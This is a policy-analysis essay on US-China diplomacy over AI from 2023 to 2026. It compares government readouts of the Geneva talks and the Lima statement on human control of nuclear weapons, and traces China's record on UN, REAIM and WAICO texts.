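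Yang Tao, director-general of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. The office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Wang Yi directed, also sent a representative, so the delegation could reach Xi through few intermediaries. American officials had said beforehand that the planning agency and the foreign ministry would jointly lead the Chinese side, but the Chinese readout names only Yang as its chair.

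According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author had taken part in several expert discussions on AI governance, these appointments suggest that China saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States, with AI safety second, while the Americans wanted a professional exchange about risk. China chose its foreign ministry's department for North America to lead, even though the ministry's arms control department handled international negotiations on AI governance. The Americans sent specialists in technology and security. Lucero's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published by Project Syndicate in August 2024, similarly said that for China the talks were "first and foremost about US-China relations".

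That seems right, but the choice of Yang is by itself only modest evidence for it. A foreign ministry might well give any new dialogue with Washington to the department that handles US relations, whatever the subject. China also brought agencies that govern AI, including the internet regulator, which had written the country's binding rules on AI-generated content. Chhabra's field, technology and national security, covered more than safety, and a Chinese delegate could easily have associated it with export controls.

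Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, so the delegations could discuss military uses of AI but were badly placed to agree on anything about them. The absence matters more on the Chinese side, because none of the civilian bodies in Geneva had authority over the armed forces.

### Two accounts of the same day

The White House issued a short statement on May 15, and the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department posted its own on social media. Geopolitechs reproduced the ministry's statement in Chinese and English. China's government website later published an English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

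| | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | The risks of AI, global governance and other concerns |
| Benefits | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Economic and social development |
| Principles | AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | AI should put people first and be "beneficial, safe and fair" |
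| International rules | A global consensus, with no mention of the United Nations | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Joint conclusion | None | AI brings opportunities and risks, and both sides will keep implementing the leaders' consensus |
| Future contact | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Nothing beyond the leaders' consensus |

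The lines on benefits and principles contain no commitments and are similar enough that either government could have signed the other's. The main disagreement over international rules was about who would write them. China wanted the United Nations to lead. Geopolitechs observed that the Americans avoided words like "rules" and "standards" and spoke only of consensus.

Each government mentioned only its own complaint. The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. Geopolitechs guessed that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, which American officials often raise. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, linked the Chinese complaint to the Commerce Department's chip controls and to Biden's order restricting American investment in Chinese AI.

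Only the Chinese account reports a joint conclusion, saying that both sides reaffirmed their commitment to the "important consensus" the presidents had reached at Woodside, which China calls the San Francisco meeting. On AI, that consensus was only that the governments should talk. The American account ends with a line about keeping in touch, but it describes only the US position. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons, a system escaping human control, or a date for another meeting.

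### What people said afterwards

Two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gave a much less polite account, citing four people who had been at the talks. The American delegation arrived with high hopes but quickly lost them. When the Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, meaning systems that people can no longer control, the Chinese dismissed it as academic and almost theoretical, and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

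Sullivan, who was not part of the delegation, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He thought they found American worries about misaligned AI and loss of control "a bit abstract" and little related to how China was using the technology. He believed Xi and Wang authorised the talks sincerely but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

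The article does not give the nationality of its four sources, and the only participant it quotes by name is Daniel Remler, an American who led AI policy at the State Department. The "high hopes" are also hard to reconcile with the briefings before the meeting, in which officials expected no result. Perhaps the delegation hoped for a serious discussion of dangerous systems and did not get one. Sullivan is slightly more positive in his own essay, where he writes that Geneva produced no significant results but that the two sides did identify critical areas of risk that needed more work.

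*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), published by China-US Focus a month after the talks, reports that the Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfer and suggested joint AI research and development projects. These two topics made up most of the Chinese agenda, but the Americans had publicly ruled out discussing either before they left for Geneva.

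Export controls mattered because training the most capable AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and the best chips use American technology. The Commerce Department restricted sales of such chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023, about four weeks before Woodside. As officials prepared for the Geneva meeting, Biden's administration was also planning to keep China and Russia from using the most advanced American AI models. Sullivan described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small group of technologies. Chinese officials thought the controls covered far too many technologies.

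To Beijing, it was odd to be warned about a possible future danger by the government that was restricting its access to chips. Lucero reports that many Chinese experts on AI governance suspected the American approach was a ploy to keep China in second place. Geopolitechs adds that Chinese experts had little confidence in America's own regulation. Chinese companies already had legal duties on matters such as watermarking and safety evaluation, while the United States relied mostly on companies' voluntary promises and an executive order that the next president might cancel.

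Remler did not fully believe the Chinese claims of disinterest. He said Chinese technologists followed American AI closely, and he doubted that China was behind by choice. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks two weeks before Woodside, so its government could acknowledge such dangers when it wanted to. The scepticism in Geneva may have been partly genuine and partly a way of asking for relief from the controls first.

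### Why there was no agreement, and no known second round

*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who told the Associated Press that the real test of the talks would be "whether they continue into the future". In August 2024 Sullivan met Xi and Wang in Beijing and discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks", according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). There is no public record of that round. A Bloomberg column in September 2026 described a "two-year halt in official AI safety engagement".

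The simplest explanation for the lack of an agreement is that nobody had authorised one. At Woodside, the leaders told officials only to hold talks, which they did in Geneva. Lucero argues that China's leaders consider international talks on AI too important to entrust to anyone who does not answer directly to them. This fits the Party rules that reserve diplomacy and national security for the central leadership. If so, Yang could not have made an agreement on the spot.

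But the Americans had not authorised an agreement either. The White House had promised only to "exchange views", and neither readout mentions a proposal that the Chinese delegates had to refer to Beijing. Because Washington did not ask Chinese officials to settle anything on AI, the Geneva talks are poor evidence that they cannot do so by themselves. The talks do show that officials may fully carry out an order to meet and still produce nothing if their leaders have not said what the talks should produce.

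There is better evidence that the two sides lacked a shared subject. They had described the purpose of the talks differently since Woodside, and one American aim in Geneva was to find out what China meant by "risk" and "safety". The participants' accounts of runaway AI and export controls also suggest this. The two sides could have discussed a narrower subject. On the day of the talks, South China Morning Post (2024) reported that observers expected both governments to favour human input in decisions about autonomous weapons and nuclear warheads. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. The two governments could agree on a small, specific question, but the Geneva meeting covered the risks of AI in general.

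Chinese anger over chip controls has the most consistent support in the record. Gewirtz says it made Beijing reluctant even to discuss AI. Bishop predicted before Woodside that China would use the talks to complain about the controls, and the Chinese readout and the four participants confirm that the complaint came up. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, expected the controls to remain a source of friction because the two governments could not fully separate talks on AI from the rest of their relationship.

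But the controls cannot be the whole explanation, because they were in force both when Xi agreed to the talks and when he agreed to the nuclear statement. They probably did more to reduce what China would offer without a concession in return than to prevent agreement altogether. Washington had eased an export restriction to restart cooperation on fentanyl, but it ruled out in advance any comparable concession on AI. China's delegates had little reason to offer commitments on a danger they considered remote.

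The American election of November 2024 is a weaker explanation for what happened in May, because it was still almost six months away and the lack of a planned result had more immediate causes. The election could have discouraged a second round of talks. Chinese experts already doubted that Biden's executive order on AI would survive, and Sullivan said in August that Chinese officials regarded elections and transitions as "sensitive periods". But he also said the election had not specifically come up in his meetings with Xi and Wang. China was evidently still willing to do some business with a departing president. Sullivan announced a planned call between military commanders on the same trip, and the two presidents concluded the nuclear statement after the election, when Biden had two months left in office.

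The election had a greater effect on the talks after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Sullivan says he advised the incoming team to continue the AI talks, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". Gewirtz agrees that the new administration did not want a dialogue on AI safety, an idea some of its senior officials mocked. As late as May 2026, Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* described a possible meeting as the first on AI between the two governments under Trump. Washington was not offering talks for most of the gap after Geneva, so that period can be explained without assuming that Chinese officials were waiting for Xi's permission.

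## Lima, November 2024: the statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time in Biden's presidency on November 16, 2024, at Xi's hotel in Lima, where both were attending a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Donald Trump had won the American election eleven days earlier. The meeting produced the human control statement, one sentence on keeping people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan told reporters that day that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

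### The wording in each readout

The White House readout, published the same day, has two sentences on AI and weapons. According to it, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English text beside the American one. The sentence on nuclear weapons is the same in both, except that in the Chinese text the presidents "stressed" the need for human control instead of affirming it. The Chinese text omits the American sentence on developing military AI prudently. That sentence is also missing from the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of Xinhua and from the English version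 reposted by China's Ministry of Commerce, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), so the omission was not a translator's mistake.

China probably had no objection to the content of the sentence on military AI. Its own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had used nearly the same phrase, asking countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. But only one government published that sentence, while both published the one on nuclear weapons, so the evidence that Xi agreed to anything about military AI in general is weaker.

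The readouts also differ on civilian AI. In the American text, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety. The Chinese text mentions only international cooperation and promoting "AI for good and for all". China had also left the risks of AI out of its Woodside readout.

Neither government's readout mentions AI in its sentence on nuclear weapons, so a reader has to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences, which are about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a two-paragraph notice on the Chinese government's website, makes the connection explicit by saying that the leaders want human control, "instead of AI", over the decision to use them.

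### How China came to accept it

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a stronger promise two years earlier. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. China and Russia, the other two nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, did not join the promise.

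Washington publicly asked them to do so in early May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks on AI. According to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told journalists that Washington "would welcome a similar statement" from both countries. Sullivan had probably been raising the matter privately for months by then, since he later wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate.

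The natural place to discuss the issue would have been a working-level dialogue on arms control, which existed only briefly. American and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington in November 2023 but did not meet again. In July 2024 China cancelled the talks in protest at an American arms sale to Taiwan, according to heise online's *USA and China*, which adds that Beijing had long opposed the nuclear statement. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also describes months of Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

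That left the envoy channel between Sullivan and Wang Yi, who each reported directly to his president. They had met in Vienna and Malta in 2023 and in Bangkok in January 2024. Their talks were long and private and could cover any subject, and China did not break them off in July. In late August Sullivan went to Beijing, where within three days he met Wang, Xi, and General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. A Chinese statement about nuclear weapons would need the agreement of the Party's foreign policy office, which Wang heads, the armed forces, and ultimately Xi, who leads both the Party and the commission. It is not publicly known how far the nuclear sentence advanced on that trip.

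China still refused to endorse a similar text in September, the Blueprint for Action, at a conference of governments in Seoul on military AI. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, reports that the document repeated the 2022 language on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed for China in the two months since, and he replied that he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. He did not dispute the premise of another question, that he had negotiated the sentence in advance, and said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

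Sullivan and Wang's teams almost certainly agreed on the wording before Lima, although GZERO Media wrote that the two leaders "hashed out the agreement" in their 90-minute meeting. The presidents also discussed Ukraine, North Korea, Taiwan, the South China Sea, trade and cyberattacks in that time, and two governments' readouts do not usually share the same thirteen words unless someone has settled them beforehand. Both readouts praise the envoys' work. The American text refers to a "strategic channel of communication", and the Chinese text to "China-U.S. strategic communication".

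The presidents had only to adopt the sentence as their own. This required Xi's consent, but he could have given it in Beijing and let a spokesperson announce it. Outsiders can only guess why it happened at a summit. A joint announcement let China avoid appearing to sign up to a Western text at Washington's request, and Lima was the last chance to make one with Biden. Meeting in person was not enough by itself, since the two presidents had met at Woodside without adopting the sentence.

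China does not seem to have received anything in return. In 2015 it had faced the threat of sanctions, and in 2018 a tariff increase. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Xi attacked American export controls in his opening remarks at Lima. Sullivan said hours later that the administration would keep them until its term ended. Xi may have wanted to leave relations in good order for the next president, or to look responsible compared with Russia, which was making nuclear threats. He may also have agreed because the sentence committed him to very little.

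### Was it a concession?

Sullivan has described the statement as a beginning. "You need to start somewhere," he said in Lima. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. In his 2026 essay he called the statement a hard-won first step and blamed the delay in reaching it on Chinese distrust and Russian opposition.

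The public record mostly supports Sullivan's account, although he negotiated the sentence and has an interest in making the negotiation sound difficult. China did cancel the arms control talks and decline the Seoul text. The Russian part of his account is also plausible, because China took a position that Russia had resisted when it affirmed the principle with the United States.

MacCarthy and Schonander are much less impressed by the Lima statement. They deny that it was a formal agreement and think the governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. They do not mean this as a criticism, and they recommend the statement as a model for future talks on AI, in which each side would describe its own good practice without offering restraint in exchange for the other's.

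They are right about the form. Sullivan told reporters that the readout would present the sentence "as an agreement", but the published text uses only the word "affirmed", and nobody signed it. The sentence also falls short of a promise. In 2022 the three Western governments wrote that they "will maintain" human control, whereas Biden and Xi affirmed the *need* to maintain it, and Han and Yang's Chinese version uses 应, "should". By the standards set out at the start, this is a weak political commitment with no legal force.

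Their claim that the two sides discussed only timing and context is less convincing, because in that case China could have accepted the language on offer in Seoul. The sentence it accepted in November was considerably narrower. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but leaves out the actions that inform and execute that decision. The wording evidently mattered to at least one side, but the drafts are not public, so it is impossible to tell which side asked for the narrower version.

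A harsher judgement is that China gave up nothing by making the statement, because no Chinese leader would let a machine launch nuclear weapons anyway. There are good reasons to think so. The Party punishes officials who decide important matters without authorisation, and it is hard to imagine it letting software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. China has also said since 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, which reduces the need for a very fast response. In 2021 it told other governments at the UN that weapons using AI should stay under human control. There is no sign that the Chinese military stopped or changed anything because of the Lima statement.

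The United States gave up no more than China did. Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 already required a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and according to GZERO Media, a national security memo in October 2024 wrote the rule into American AI policy.

However, the statement took more than a year, which would be strange if China had given up nothing. The concession was most likely diplomatic. China has long refused to discuss its nuclear forces with the United States, on the grounds that the American arsenal is much larger, and any joint statement on nuclear weapons makes the next refusal harder to defend. Sullivan openly hoped for that effect, saying the two countries were now "building a foundation" for working together to reduce nuclear risk. So China probably made a small concession about what it was willing to discuss, but none about what it was willing to build. Xi's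 approval was enough to overcome his diplomats' reluctance to talk about nuclear weapons with Americans, but Lima did not test whether it could overcome the military's reluctance to give up a useful system.

### What the sentence leaves out

The human control statement applies only to the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, which comes in the middle of a long process. Before that decision, satellites and radars pick up signs of an attack, computers and analysts work out whether the signs are real, and staff prepare options for the leader. After the leader chooses one, the order goes through a communications network to the crews who carry it out.

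Suppose that an AI system classified a radar signal as a missile attack, estimated the damage and recommended a response, and that the leader approved the recommendation a few minutes later. A human would have made the decision, so neither country would have departed from the statement. But if the classification was wrong, human control would have achieved very little. The 2022 wording deals with this danger better, because the actions "critical to informing" a decision include warning and analysis. It requires people to be involved in those actions but does not forbid using AI in them.

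A resolution from the UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), describes several risks. AI systems may "hallucinate", or produce false outputs that look reliable. People tend to trust a machine's output, which is known as automation bias. Faster analysis can also make leaders feel they have less time to act. Klare (2025) adds in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could cause errors in the systems leaders rely on.

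These concerns apply more and more to China. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a growing network of early-warning satellites and radars, which would allow China to launch its missiles before incoming ones landed. A country that plans to launch on warning has only minutes to check whether an attack is real, so it has much more reason to let software do the checking than a country that plans to wait out the attack.

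The word "control" also has no agreed meaning. According to the Arms Control Association, a human is usually said to be "in the loop" if a weapon cannot engage a target until a person selects and authorises it, and "on the loop" if the system can act alone but a person can stop it. Biden and Xi did not choose between the two, although "control over the decision" fits the first more naturally. Russia has objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. That is true, although Russia may have been looking for a reason to refuse.

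The two governments also did not arrange any way to check compliance. Verification would be very hard even if they wanted it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the software in a nuclear command system is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and engineers can change it overnight. Even if an inspector got in and found a button that a human officer has to press, the button would not show whether the officer weighed the evidence or always did what the computer advised.

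### After Biden left office

When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the understanding, he said, "No, obviously not." American policy on this point did not change. France, the United Kingdom and the United States restated their 2022 commitment in full in an *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the UN on October 31, 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration reported to the next Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, in May 2026, that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use.

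Both American statements go further than the sentence agreed in Lima. They also continue a policy that the United States had adopted before Lima, which the October statement calls "long-standing" without mentioning China. They are therefore good evidence that Washington still believes in human control, but not that it feels bound by what Biden said to Xi.

China's later statements are more general. In November 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a government white paper on arms control. In the passage that the Arms Control Association quotes, the paper says that humans must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. This is consistent with the Lima statement and broader in that it covers weapons of every kind. But the passage reads like China's older position on military AI and does not single out the decision to use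 nuclear weapons. China has neither disowned the Lima statement nor added to it.

Neither country was keen to go further in a larger group. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the United States and China declined to join the declaration when governments met again on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, spoke there in favour of "human-centered" military AI and of prudence.

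The most direct test came in late 2025, when Mexico proposed the General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Its preamble takes note of the Chinese and American affirmation of November 16, 2024, and urges other states to make similar ones. The more ambitious operative part demands human control and oversight over the command systems as a whole, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that AI will not by itself start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

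| Text | Who accepted it | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| Western paper, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | 118 states, with the United States opposed and China abstaining | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI |

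The General Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The resolution cited the statement by the United States and China as an example, but the United States voted against adoption. China abstained, as RSIS notes in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), and no state with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

The United States, Britain and France still supported the principle of human control in the Lima statement. They complained that the text did not give enough weight to the possible benefits of AI, but repeated their commitment to human control in the next sentence. The United States had become hostile to UN work on military AI in general. Klare reports that it supported a broader resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against the 2025 version, calling it a step towards "a global governance regime".

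China's abstention is harder to interpret. The resolution would have extended human control from the leader's decision to the warning and communications systems around it, which the Lima sentence avoids. It also asked nuclear states to publish their doctrines, and China is unusually secretive about its arsenal. Either would be reason enough to abstain. India, another nuclear power, abstained even though its delegate affirmed that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United Nations transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), he says that countries lack a common understanding of the concepts and that AI might improve command systems. Chinese officials could have made the same argument. At the same meeting, Egypt's delegate complained that Mexico had already made the text much less ambitious in an effort to win over the nuclear powers, who "still elected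 to turn their back".

The General Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle of human control into practice. Sullivan had hoped the statement would lead to further work on nuclear risk, but neither government made any such work public in the twenty months after it.

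## Commitments China made without a US president, 2023–2026

Two weeks before Xi met Biden at Woodside in November 2023, China joined the Bletchley Declaration, which covered the risks of AI in more detail than either leader's readout of the meeting. Over the next three years, China accepted several more texts on AI and refused others in negotiations that did not involve a US president meeting with Xi. These cases test the claim that only a summit with a US president can produce a binding Chinese commitment.

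### Declarations and resolutions, 2023–2025

Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. Six months later, Chinese delegates at the Geneva talks dismissed a similar danger as academic, according to people who were there.

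The declaration has no legal force and requires very little. The countries resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, and they plan to identify shared risks and write their own policies, while recognising that approaches may differ. On the second day a smaller group issued a more practical statement about governments and AI companies working together, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China is not among the countries listed. Its absence may reflect the guest list more than China's own position, because Britain had reserved some sessions for like-minded countries.

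In 2024 China and the United States co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations. On March 21 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, an American proposal on safe and trustworthy AI, without a vote. It had more than 120 co-sponsors. On July 1 the Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, introduced it. The Geneva talks took place between the two resolutions and ended without a common text.

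The March resolution calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, which is more demanding than anything about AI in the Woodside or Lima readouts. Human rights groups have long argued that some Chinese surveillance systems do not comply. China could co-sponsor the resolution anyway because the Assembly can only make recommendations to its members, and no one is assigned to decide which systems fail to comply. Both resolutions also exclude military AI.

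China has done more to follow up on the July resolution, which it proposed. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said at a regular press conference on October 26, 2026, that China had since set up a group of supportive countries at the UN, published an action plan and released a progress report. But this is weak evidence that China keeps difficult promises, because Beijing wants to spread Chinese models and training among developing countries anyway.

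The Paris AI summit of February 2025 took place three weeks after Trump returned to office. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member, attended as Xi's special representative. China signed the closing statement along with about 60 other parties, while the United States and Britain declined. The signatories want AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and to be available to more countries. The statement is not legally binding and covers the dangers of advanced AI in less detail than the Bletchley Declaration. China's signature shows that Xi can send a senior politician to accept an AI statement without getting anything from Washington in return.

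### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel's 40 experts summarise research and do not tell governments what to do. According to IISD, a policy research institute, China and the United States each have two experts on the panel.

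China and the United States disagreed about whether the panel should exist. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's role. China voted in favour, Newsday reported. Its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

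China took the same position at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. Jia Guide, its ambassador to the UN there, spoke about the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that he defended the right of countries to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", presumably a reference to American pressure to avoid Chinese technology. Xinhua's summary of the speech mentions no limit that China would accept on its own AI.

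The meeting ended with general appeals. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, but they did not agree on any specific measures. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the panel has since begun to publish short thematic papers, following its preliminary report in July. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue noted in September that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. In October the Assembly's president appointed the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis to chair the second session, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. They have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about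 priorities before a UN review that September.

By late 2026 China had supported two new UN bodies, but neither had asked it to do anything difficult. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, argues that these UN efforts cannot lead to binding rules and notes that governments are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

### Military AI: one acceptance and two refusals

China has been much more selective at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China endorsed the closing "call to action" along with the United States and more than 50 other countries. Tan Jian, its ambassador to the Netherlands, spoke for China. The Spanish Foreign Ministry summarises the call to action as urging states to prioritise the responsible development and use of military AI. The document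 does not mention nuclear weapons, although Washington, London and Paris had published their own promise on the subject about seven months earlier.

China refused the next two documents. At Seoul in September 2024, it sent a delegation but did not endorse the Blueprint for Action, which more than 60 countries accepted. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP report, stresses the blueprint's line on keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions and notes that the blueprint was non-binding.

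Governments met in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, and produced a document called Pathways to Action. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that the document leaves out human control over nuclear weapons, although an expert commission had recommended a legally binding agreement on it. China's delegate, Li Chijiang, called for prudence at the meeting, but China still did not endorse the document. The nuclear line is therefore a less convincing explanation for China's earlier decision not to endorse than it first appears.

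The Pathways document also goes further than the 2023 text. According to RSIS, it covers structured testing throughout the life of a military AI system and national policies that keep humans responsible for it. The Spanish Foreign Ministry described the meeting's purpose as "moving from principles to implementation". China may have objected to that shift. It may also have seen no reason to sign once the United States had declined, since refusing had few consequences when Washington was refusing too. RSIS counted 40 endorsements from the 85 states present, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons.

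### A legally binding agreement on civilian AI

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, is the clearest counterexample to the claim about summits. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Wang Yi signed for the Chinese government. On November 6, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decided to ratify the agreement.

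China accepted this binding AI treaty through the procedure in its own law, and the United States did not take part. Xi clearly supported the treaty. Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) records that he gave the keynote address in Shanghai the day after the signing, before an audience that included the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand.

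The duties in the agreement mostly concern running the organisation. Magliveras explains that members must pay annual contributions and give at least a year's notice before they leave. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its aims include spreading access to the technology, aligning technical standards and addressing risks, but no article he describes would require China to restrict a model or let foreigners inspect one. Another aim is a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, which sounds like another complaint about American export controls.

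WAICO might later adopt stricter rules. Magliveras thinks it could issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. Its Council would have to approve them by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. WAICO's founding agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so a very small group could make the decisions at first. At a Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference on November 9, 2026, Guo said that there were 38 founding members and that China was "taking the lead" in ratifying. The agreement was probably not yet in force then.

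### What China accepts and what it refuses

| Text | Who acted for China | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | Ambassador | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Vice minister | Joined | Joined |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | UN mission | Co-sponsored | Proposed |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Ambassador | Proposed | Co-sponsored |
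| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | Government delegation | Declined | Endorsed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Vice premier | Signed | Declined |
| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | UN mission | Voted in favour | Voted against |
| REAIM pathways, February 2026 | Deputy department head | Declined | Declined |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Foreign minister | Signed and ratified | Did not sign |

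Of these texts, only the WAICO agreement is meant to create legal duties for China.

Neither the number of countries involved, the host, nor American support explains China's choices. China has joined some large groups and refused to join others, and at Lima it made a statement with the United States alone. It accepted texts at meetings in Britain and the Netherlands but not in South Korea, though all three are American allies. It signed in Paris without the United States, and declined in Seoul even though the United States endorsed the text.

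Whether a text is civilian or military matters more. China accepted every civilian text in the table but only one of the three military ones, and it abstained in the UN vote on AI in nuclear command. This fits the division of authority in Beijing, where civilian ministries and diplomats cannot commit the armed forces. An ambassador could endorse the 2023 call to action because it required almost nothing of the military. But Chinese leaders may have disliked the later texts, in which case better coordination between ministries and the military would not have changed their decisions.

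How specific a text is also matters, even for civilian AI. In May 2024 South Korea and Britain held a follow-up to the Bletchley summit in Seoul, separate from the military meeting that September. There, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to work on thresholds for when a model's risks would become severe. China did accept specific duties in the WAICO agreement, such as paying dues. The difference seems to be whether a duty could limit China's most powerful systems. That explanation fits the cases best, but there are only about ten, and China has rarely given its reasons in public.

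### Are these texts too vague to count?

Most of these promises are so vague that a government could hardly break them. The Bletchley Declaration does not specify how much cooperation it requires, and a country could ignore the Paris statement for years without anyone being able to prove a breach. If vague texts do not count as commitments, China has made very few commitments outside summits.

The summit texts are not much stronger by the same standard. At Woodside, China made a specific promise to hold talks on AI and kept it, but the promise did not limit what China did with AI. At Lima, the leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is fairly clear what would violate that statement, but outsiders could not see a violation, and neither government accepted a legal duty. On civilian AI, Bletchley was stronger than either summit. A Chinese vice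 minister accepted language there about catastrophic harm and problems of control, whereas the Chinese readouts from Woodside and Lima did not mention the risks of AI.

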